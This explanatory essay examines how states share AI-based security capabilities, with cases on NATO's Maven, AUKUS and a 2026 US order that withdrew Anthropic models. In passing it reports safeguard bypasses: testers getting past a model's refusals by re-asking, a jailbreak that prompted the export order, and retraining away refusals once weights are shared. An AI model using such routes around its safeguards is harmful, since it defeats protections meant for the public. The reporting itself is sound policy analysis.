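# Giving Allies and Adversaries National Security Capabilities Built on Advanced AI: Deterrence, Proliferation and the Incentive to Race

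## What does it mean to give another state an AI-based security capability?

States share security capabilities selectively. They sell weapons, train foreign officers, pass on intelligence and warn one another of attacks. Advanced AI has added to what they can share. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, can find flaws in software, write code to exploit those flaws and help plan biological experiments. Only a few countries have companies that can build such models, so other countries have to ask for or buy them, build weaker ones or go without.

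Suppose a state has an AI model that finds software flaws better than any human team. An ally asks for it to protect its power grid. A neutral state asks too, because its hospitals run the same software. So does a rival, which argues that everyone is safer when everyone patches. Before sorting the three by friendship, the state has to decide what it would be sharing. A list of flaws would let the ally fix its grid, while a copy of the model would also let it break into someone else's grid and pass the copy on to a friend.

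### What can change hands

A transfer is any act by which one state, or a company under its law, gives another state an AI-based security capability or the means to build one. Most transfers fall into six kinds, ordered here roughly from the easiest to take back to the hardest.

| Transfer | What the recipient can do | What it can pass on | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results (a warning, a list of flaws) | Fix the flaws on the list, or exploit them elsewhere | The results | It can stop sending more |
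| Hosted access (the model stays on the supplier's computers) | Put its own questions to the model, within the supplier's limits | Answers, or the use of its account | Yes, at once |
| A limited or defence-only version | Protective work, with riskier tasks blocked | Answers if hosted, the whole model if not | Only while it stays on the supplier's computers |
| Computing chips | Train and run any model it can get | The chips, or remote use of them | It can stop new shipments, but hardly recall old ones |
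| Know-how | Build, improve or test models of its own | All of it | No |
| Model weights | Everything the model can do, without safeguards | Perfect copies | No |

Finished results, such as a warning or a list of software flaws, can't be taken back once shared, but they come first on the scale because they go out of date. A list of flaws loses its value as people patch them, and the recipient doesn't learn from it how to find others. Until the flaws are patched, though, an attacker could use the same list to choose targets. Some commercial products already work close to this end of the scale. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model from the American developer Anthropic, describes a tool called Claude Security that scans a customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the tool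 now runs on that newer model. Anthropic otherwise reserves Mythos 5.2 for vetted users, so the customer gets the restricted model's findings without using the model directly.

Hosted access gives the recipient more freedom while letting the supplier cut off use. *Structured access* (2022) made the general case for this kind of controlled, arm's-length use instead of publishing models outright. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor and cap use, spot odd patterns, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access or retire the model. By default, Anthropic requires users of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Hosted access also comes in different levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates plain use from access that lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further for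 their own needs) without downloading it.

The controls that reassure the supplier create risks for the recipient. An ally that submits its grid's control software to a foreign company's servers shows that company where the grid is weak, and it depends on a service that the supplier can cut off in a crisis. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, send no data back to the provider, and the provider cannot change or retire them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists both features among their benefits.

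A defence-only version of a model can be a good compromise while the supplier hosts it, but its limits are weaker than the name suggests. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, which anyone may use, and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for any user but blocks other cyber tasks that the company considers risky. If the supplier hands over the weights, most of that protection is lost, because the filters run on the supplier's side and the recipient can often train away the model's remaining refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals simply by asking again a few times.

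An arrangement between governments could also keep the weights in the supplying country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership with allies in which the computers would be in the United States, under American guard. It compares the partnership to the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft programme in which the United States has first access and the largest defence benefit, and allies have limited access.

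Chips are general-purpose, so the neutral state could buy them for hospital scheduling and later use them to train a hacking model. Suppliers that build their own data centres abroad, hoping to keep control, run a different risk. A December 2024 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warned that a host government could use its physical access to steal model weights, or seize the whole site if it thought a breakthrough was near, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

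Know-how is the least visible thing to transfer, and people sometimes share it in the name of safety. To find out whether a model can help with an attack, testers must first learn how to draw that ability out of it, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) points out that the same methods would help someone misuse the model. Each additional recipient also raises the chance of a leak. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that joint safety research with a rival may improve the rival's models relative to the leader's, and that modelling the cyber threat to a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

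Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, shrink it to run on cheaper machines, build it into a program that acts by itself and pass the result on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* stresses that this can happen without the maker's knowledge. Weights have no equivalent of the permissive action link, the coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working without authorisation. Know-how is just as hard to take back, but turning it into a working system takes chips, engineers and time, whereas weights are useful as soon as the recipient has the machines to run them.

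### Who decides

The state in the example "has" its model only in a loose sense, because a company built it, mostly with private money. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by the American developer OpenAI, compares private and military spending. Private AI investment in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies spent several times that on AI computing infrastructure in 2025. The US Defense Department's 2025 budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion. Pruet and colleagues' estimate is rough, but they think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

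A company often makes the first decision about who gets a capability. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, and earlier in 2026 it extended Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A foreign grid operator with that kind of access makes its country harder to attack, whether or not any government has signed an agreement.

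Governments take part mainly by permitting or forbidding the sale. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, announced a rule meant to stop buyers from getting around export limits on advanced chips by renting computing power in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they serve a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers, because officials fear that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Washington has also controlled models, and in 2026 its restrictions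 reached allies.

Officials disagree about what these capabilities are for. The Carnegie Endowment divided the American debate into three strategies. Control keeps the best technology within a small group of allies, diffusion sells it widely before Chinese firms do, and leverage trades access for concessions. Much of the disagreement is about timing. People who expect sudden, enormous gains from AI tend to favor control, while those who expect decades of gradual adoption tend to favor diffusion.

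### What the models can do in late 2026

The cyber capability in the example now exists. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new ways to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in testing, the model built a complete attack on a hardened browser. Once the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. Government testers at AISI found in spring 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview could finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, although the network had no active defenders. Models have improved since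 then. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a cyber benchmark where Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored 61.7%. The evidence is more mixed in biology. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, against an expert average of 0.22. But Anthropic also judged that it could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a new weapon, because it produces few original ideas and makes mistakes that only experts catch.

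### Deterrence, proliferation and the security dilemma

Both fields are dual-use, meaning they have protective or civilian uses as well as harmful ones. If a model finds a flaw so that a hospital can patch it, a criminal could use the same finding to break in. Developers cannot cleanly separate these uses, even when they assess each request individually. Anthropic concedes that its cyber filters block some harmless work.

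The case for sharing rests largely on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, as when the ally uses the model to fix security flaws in its grid and leaves an intruder little to gain. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. The ally might warn that it will answer any attack on its grid with an AI-assisted attack on the attacker's own networks. The two can overlap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a possible stand-off, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states restrain their AI projects because rivals threaten to sabotage them. Such sabotage would both punish a project and stop it. In extended deterrence, a state discourages attacks on an ally by promising to defend it. The leading state might declare, for instance, that it will treat an AI-run attack on the ally's hospitals as an attack on itself.

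The case against giving another state such a capability begins with proliferation, the spread or growth of a dangerous capability. In horizontal proliferation, more actors gain the capability, as when a neutral state receives a hacking model's weights and can then break into networks it couldn't before. Vertical proliferation occurs when a state that already has the capability expands it, for example by letting its military run a hacking model on live networks with nobody approving each step.

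Giving an ally this capability can also create a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, a rival sees the ally scan its own networks with a model that could also write attacks, and speeds up work on its own model. Scholars have carried this idea over from nuclear arms races, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model of AI competition that combines the security dilemma with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. How strongly the rival reacts may depend on how it expects AI to develop. In a two-country example, Pruet and colleagues argue that a state that is permanently behind has little reason to attack the leader's AI programme if the benefits arrive gradually, but much more reason if it expects a sudden, decisive advantage.

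### Three tests for a transfer

The merits of a transfer depend first on which attacks the capability would defeat or deter, and whether a more limited transfer would protect the recipient equally well. For example, if a list of vulnerabilities is enough to secure an ally's power grid, sharing the model's weights as well adds risk and very little protection.

The second test is what the transfer spreads, which should be judged against what the recipient could get anyway. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On those figures, refusing the neutral state hosted access to a cyber model may withhold the capability for less than a year, after which the state could run an open-weight version that nobody can monitor or switch off. The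 delay could be longer, because AISI does not assume that open models will match the large jump closed models made in spring 2026.

The remaining test is how a transfer changes what others build, and it applies equally to a refusal. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Saudi Arabia, facing limits on American chips, formed more joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Without those limits, the chips might have helped create another competitor at the frontier and tempted one more government to cut corners on safety to keep up.

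## Does giving allies advanced AI deter attacks on them?

Suppose a government considering an attack values success at G, expects to lose C in the attempt, including from retaliation, and thinks it has a probability p of succeeding. It has reason to attack when p × G is greater than C. If G is 100 and C is 20, any chance of success above 20% is enough. Deterrence by denial lowers p, and deterrence by punishment raises C. Real governments don't calculate this neatly, but their decisions depend on their own estimate of p, and an ally can improve its defences a great deal without changing that estimate.

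### What sharing is supposed to do

The most direct benefit is better cyber defence, which is much of the appeal of access to Anthropic's Mythos models. It is harder to establish how much the models help defenders. AISI's simulated company network had no active defenders, so its results measure what a model can do for an attacker. Defenders also have to patch faster than attackers with similar models can find the remaining flaws, and patching doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

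Earlier warning helps against attacks that depend on surprise, because the ally can move troops or disperse aircraft before the first strike. But warning alone may not deter an attack. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States publicly predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway. Pruet and colleagues add that better awareness of a rival's position can even encourage adventurism if it makes a state confident of winning.

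Shared systems also let forces fight together. An attacker will find it harder to isolate one country if several armies see the same map and can direct each other's drones. Pooling data also gives each country's tools more examples to train on. One navy may have few recordings of a rival's newest submarine, but three navies together will have more.

The last mechanism works through the ally's behaviour rather than the attacker's, since a country that already has good protection has less reason to build a dangerous system of its own. American officials sometimes complain about the same behaviour, which they call free-riding. An ally that relies on American technology and builds little itself looks restrained when it forgoes a hazardous frontier model, but like a free-rider when it forgoes air defence. Washington can't easily ask an ally for more work on air defence and less on frontier models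 when both depend on the same chips and engineers.

### NATO's Maven Smart System

NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System tests several of these claims. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into a picture of the battlefield and helps officers make decisions faster. It is a platform rather than a frontier model. According to NATO (2026), it connects command systems and supports any AI model, including ones from France's Mistral and America's Meta.

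NATO's communications agency and Palantir finalised a deal for Palantir's Maven system on 25 March 2025, according to the agency's announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025). The agency bought the system for NATO's operational command, and each member still decides what its own armed forces use. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, written for the defence publisher Janes, reports that allies skipped competitive bidding and completed the purchase in six months. A NATO representative said that nine member countries were already using the software.

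NATO's intended use of Maven is close to the textbook case for early warning. Harici's *NATO deploys Palantir AI software to track Russian troop movements*, which relays a July 2026 report in The Times, says NATO will use the software to follow Russian forces near its eastern border in real time, look for weak points in the alliance's defence plans and suggest where to put troops.

There is decent evidence that Maven works as software. NATO says it met all of the command's requirements on 22 June 2026 and can now run on the alliance's classified network. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), Colonel Arnel David, who runs the programme with a team of eight, reported that NATO had connected 15 systems to it in under a year. Users had built just under 50 new applications. In an exercise called Steadfast Deterrence, Maven automated the script and the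 simulated enemy's responses. This helps the people who run exercises, but it is far from showing that Maven could help stop an invasion.

Combat provides stronger evidence, but about how well Maven helps an army fight rather than whether it deters attacks. AFCEA cites reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. If the reports are right, the system makes retaliation faster, which raises C for anyone thinking of attacking a country that has it. Ukraine has also used Maven widely, but Russia had already attacked, so Ukraine's experience can't show whether the software would have prevented the war. Russia has not invaded a NATO member since June 2026, but that doesn't settle much because it had not done so before then either.

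The purchase also shows how quickly a software advantage can fade. Procurement took six months, and installation and testing took another fifteen. On AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models caught up with earlier closed ones in less than a year. If they catch up at a similar pace in other military uses, freely available models would have overtaken NATO's original choice before the system was ready. Maven's ability to swap in new models is a sensible answer, but someone has to keep supplying them. An attacker planning for next year cares more about whether deliveries will continue than about what the ally has already received.

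In October 2026, Ukraine reported that Starshield, a military satellite service run by the American company SpaceX, had stopped working on its fast-moving platforms, which hampered the drones it uses to intercept Russian attacks. Gray (2026) reported in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* that American and Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. The following month, Ukraine reported further disruption along the entire front line.

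Palantir's Louis Mosley told Gray that Maven has "no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could turn it off. Mosley also said customers can run it without Palantir staff. Even if all of that is true, an ally could still fall behind if the supplier withdrew, because the ally's copy would keep working but would not improve, while the attacker's software improved.

### Do allies with American AI build less of their own?

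European allies seem to be building more of their own systems. France and Germany declined to adopt Maven for their own forces, citing concern about relying on an American company, and the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" to let a private company's employees into the national military database. In July 2026, President Macron and Chancellor Merz signed a declaration promising a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). The starting point is Arcadia, a command system that France hopes to have ready for field use by mid-2027.

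The Netherlands is a better test, since it already uses some Palantir software. It wants a European replacement within two years. Germany is also looking for an alternative and is prepared to accept a weaker product. A person familiar with its shortlist, which leaves Palantir out, told Reuters that the candidates wouldn't match Palantir but should deliver about 80% of what the military needs within a year. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* reports this estimate and a warning from the Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, that Europe's expertise is "very fragmented".

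Changing suppliers doesn't remove the worry about dependence. *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes internal notes showing that officials in Berlin feared Arcadia would replace dependence on the United States with dependence on France.

Protection may still reduce allies' urge to build their own systems. Security guarantees helped hold back some allied nuclear programmes, and Europe might be building even more if Washington had refused to sell. These systems are also for managing battles, and pose much less danger than a new frontier model would. But the European record suggests that delivering a product isn't enough to stop allies from seeking alternatives. The countries now doing so doubt that they could count on Maven in a dispute with Washington, though they don't complain that it works badly.

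### AI in the AUKUS partnership

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States share technology by developing it together through AUKUS, a partnership they founded in 2021. Its first pillar will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers other advanced military technology, including AI.

The clearest example of pooled data comes from an exercise in July 2025, when the partners put jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft to analyse signals from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms let forces find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but doesn't say how much faster. At the same exercise the partners used AI on air, land and sea vehicles to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing. Nine months earlier, crews in Australia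 and the United States had remotely controlled each other's autonomous vehicles across the Pacific. In March 2026 the three armies met on Salisbury Plain in England and exchanged drone and sensor data in near real time through a shared command hub.

These trials support the claims about fighting together and pooling data, but they were short, the enemy was imaginary, and the results come from the governments that paid for them. The partners' most visible change has been to export paperwork. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), David Nockels, who leads the second pillar for Australia, said that about 620 Australian organisations had registered to trade without export permits. They had filed nearly 2,500 notices of planned transfers to the other two countries, and the exemption had covered over $460 million in exports. Those figures are for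 defence and dual-use technology in general, and the partners still exclude some sensitive items from the exemption.

The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* notes that commentators had begun to call AUKUS's second pillar a "solution in search of a problem", with an agenda too broad for quick results. The partners did not announce their first large joint project until May 2026. It will produce equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027.

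Nockels rejected the charge that the second pillar of AUKUS had achieved nothing, explaining that much of its work is classified. That may well be a fair answer to taxpayers, but it is hard to reconcile with Nockels's claim that AUKUS contributes to "deterrence by denial", because classified work is unlikely to deter adversaries who don't know about it.

### The problem of secret capabilities

Suppose an attacker will attack an ally only if it believes it has at least a 20% chance of success. Its real chance is 50% if the ally is undefended, and a shared AI system cuts that to 10%. If the ally keeps the system secret, the attacker still believes its chance is 50% and attacks. The system makes the attack likely to fail, but the ally still has to fight. If the ally explains how the system works, the attacker can look for a way around it and might raise its chance to 30%. It would then still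 attack, with better odds than if the ally had said nothing. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the ally needs to convince the attacker that its defences have improved without revealing how.

Showing a rival what an ally can do is harder with software than with most weapons. Other countries can detect a nuclear test or photograph a new missile, but Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data centre may be almost impossible for an adversary to see. They also consider it difficult to decide when to reveal such capabilities. As a compromise, the AUKUS governments can announce after an exercise that an algorithm found submarines quickly, without revealing which sounds it used to find them. A sceptical rival may discount the announcement, though, because success is easy to claim. Repeatedly defeating real attacks would be more convincing, but each of those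 attacks would itself be a failure of deterrence.

Some capabilities remain more useful than others after adversaries learn how they work. A patched flaw stays patched even if everyone knows how the ally found it. A submarine-hunting algorithm is easier to counter once disclosed, because a crew that learns which sounds it detects can try to run the submarine differently. This is one reason to share cyber defence, particularly in forms that lead to repairs.

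An ally can also lose a secret advantage when others discover the secret independently. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication, and kept it secret for years until outside researchers rediscovered and published it. Capable AI could make such rediscoveries happen sooner, and an ally whose defence relies on one secret technique may get no warning that it has stopped working.

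### Waltz, Sagan and the limits of the nuclear comparison

The broader dispute about arming more states began long before advanced AI. In 1981 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more stable. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, summarises his claim as being that nuclear weapons would compel political leaders to behave rationally. A leader can hope to win a conventional war with few losses, but attacking a nuclear-armed country risks the loss of cities, a danger that even a leader without special wisdom can see.

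Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, replied that nuclear weapons are handled by military organisations rather than leaders, and that these organisations have their own habits and interests. They may press for a preventive strike while a rival is still building its arsenal. They may also leave their own weapons open to a first strike, or let an accident happen by following a routine that nobody checked. Sagan argued that Waltz described how a sensible state would behave and then assumed that armies and air forces would behave the same way.

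Waltz's argument holds only if the attacker can see what it faces and retaliation is close to certain. The problem of secret capabilities undermines the first condition for AI. The second is also hard to meet. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles can survive a surprise attack and answer it, but a cyber weapon depends on a flaw in the target's software, which the target might fix at any time, perhaps without knowing that anyone was relying on it. An ally that threatens to shut down an attacker's ports with AI-written code therefore can't be sure that the code will work when needed. If its threat of punishment is believable, that is probably because of its ordinary forces or its treaty with the United States.

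Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. Satellites can see where a missile was launched, but an intruder on a computer network can route an attack through a third country. Pruet and colleagues list misattribution among the dangers of AI in a crisis. Sharing AI could make attackers even harder to identify. If Washington and ten allies all use versions of the same hacking model, a country attacked with one may struggle to tell which of them was responsible, or whether somebody stole the model.

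Sagan's side of the debate applies more easily to AI. Every new recipient is another organisation that can misconfigure a system, trust a false alarm or give the wrong person a password. But nearly all the danger in Sagan's argument comes from weapons that can destroy a city, and a tool that maps troop movements or patches hospital software can do far less damage if mishandled. The objection is therefore strongest against sharing models that can also attack, and weak against sharing a list of software repairs.

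### The 2026 debate over "friendly" proliferation

Some American strategists have recently revived the idea that a few trusted allies should have their own nuclear weapons. Chevreuil interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities and asked how their own circles viewed the idea. Twenty-one described the outlook as negative, 4 as clearly positive and 15 as mixed or becoming more positive, while 2 said nobody discussed it. Thirty thought it unlikely to become official policy. Nuclear weapons specialists tended to be more opposed than experts on grand strategy or particular regions.

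Supporters want allies to carry more of the burden and to make China's planning harder. The second aim has a precedent in the 1950s, when, as Chevreuil recounts, strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter considered whether separate British and French nuclear commands would leave an enemy less certain of what would follow an attack. The same could hold for AI. If France, Germany and the Netherlands run different systems, an attacker can't blind them all with one exploit, and Washington can't switch them all off. Europe's duplicated effort may therefore add some resilience, though it would also weaken the common picture that Maven is meant to provide.

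In *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (2026), Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment argues against allies acquiring nuclear weapons. Two of his main objections are that nuclear-armed allies would take more risks and that the United States would still end up in their wars. Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt in 1956 against strong American objections, drew a Soviet nuclear threat, and withdrew only after Washington applied economic pressure. In 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke a North Korean response that would justify martial law. That could have pulled in the American forces stationed in South Korea. Dalton argues that if a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, Beijing would expect American involvement and plan strikes on American forces whether or not they had joined in.

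Both objections apply to attack-capable AI, and the risk of entanglement may be greater. A government can start a cyber operation with far fewer people than an invasion of Egypt required, so its patron is less likely to notice the preparations. The target may then blame the patron because the tools are American. Purely defensive help carries less of this risk, but an ally that feels safe behind good defences may still provoke a conflict it would otherwise have avoided.

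Dalton also points out that weapons outlast friendly relations between states. The United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it wanted help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and that programme later supplied technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. The Soviet Union helped China develop nuclear weapons before the two countries fell out. AI is partly different because it loses value faster. A warhead from the 1980s is still dangerous, but a two-year-old AI model may be of little use against current defences. An ally that changes sides and has the model's weights can keep improving it, but loses access to its former partner's next model.

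Supplying AI as a continuing service also changes how a 1965 argument about nuclear weapons applies. William Foster, then head of the US arms control agency, doubted that Washington could spread nuclear weapons as selectively as it liked, or stay out of the conflicts that followed. Several of Chevreuil's experts drew a related paradox from Foster's work, that an ally with its own bomb no longer has to listen to the country that helped it get one. Four of the 42 experts defined friendly proliferation as a large extension of today's arrangements, under which the United States keeps custody of the nuclear warheads it stations in Europe. Some experts liked this version because it seemed to leave Washington with influence. Hosted AI offers that influence more easily, since the supplier can limit an ally's use remotely, without sending soldiers.

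Washington's power to cut off an ally's AI weakens the deterrent. Washington could use that power to stop the ally from starting a war, but it could also use it during a war that somebody else started, and an attacker may count on that. An ally could reduce the risk by running the current version on its own computers and relying on the supplier only for upgrades. It would then have months to find a replacement if the upgrades stopped, but the supplier would have less power to restrain it.

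## What happened when the United States restricted its allies' access in 2026?

In June 2026 an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all users worldwide, which cut off every US ally at once. The controls lasted 18 days. Officials and the company had already argued for two months over who should have such models, and the dispute continued into the autumn.

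### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to 11 named partners, such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Most allied governments did not get this early access. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model at first.

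Within weeks Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, attributes the objection to concerns about security and computing power. That same week Anthropic was looking into a report that a small group from a private online forum had used Mythos without permission. Officials also feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve the new organisations without slowing the government's own use.

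The second ground is limited computing capacity, which has little to do with proliferation. A hosted model runs on the supplier's chips, so an ally's queries compete with those of American agencies. Demand would probably peak during a large cyberattack, so Washington would be least willing to share the service when the ally needed it most.

On 2 June Anthropic announced the larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic also predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

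### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the next version on 9 June in two forms. Fable 5, with its filters, went to the public, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

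The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had reportedly found for Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the treasury secretary, and that the letter followed within about a day.

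The two sides described that finding very differently (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow trick that turned up a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

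A feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic complicates both accounts. Months before the June order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But the feud alone doesn't explain what came next. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to users vetted by federal officials, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

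Allies had a chance to complain almost at once, because the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in the French resort of Evian the following Monday. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations had raised a plan to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models, mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One of them said that a partner might be a country or a company, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The distinction matters because France, as a partner, could decide which French hospitals get access first, whereas Washington would choose company partners one at a time.

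The US government restored access to American companies first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners", all of them US organisations, could have Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Allied defenders most wanted Mythos 5, however. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for it while the company negotiated with officials.

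### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department based the order on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The department had used the same tool to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, June 2026 was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

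Shipping a chip to France is an export. It is less clear whether a French engineer in Lyon receives an export by querying a model in Virginia, since the model stays where it is and only its answer crosses the Atlantic. If the same engineer queries the model from Boston, nothing has to cross a border. The Commerce Department can still regulate some cases like this through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

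Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone query a model is a "release", because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In 2016 Commerce explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release and that potential access isn't one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy many of a model's skills by training on its answers, so access amounts to release. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule exempts ordinary finished programs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from one to its source code.

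Rozenshtein considers another theory, that an answer explaining how to build a restricted hacking tool might itself be an export, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This theory seems sounder, but it would support control of dangerous answers more readily than a ban on all foreign use. To justify the ban, Commerce would have to show that Fable's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute. The letter also named the models rather than any particular kind of answer.

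Commerce's choice of legal provisions was also odd. One provision concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. The order used it to shut out everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so it also applied to a Dutch water company. Commerce also cited a broader power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits allies better but still requires an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover such use.

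On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion Legaltech, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It argued that the directive exceeded every legal power that might support it, and that the model and its answers are protected "informational materials". Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case less urgent but left its legal questions unresolved.

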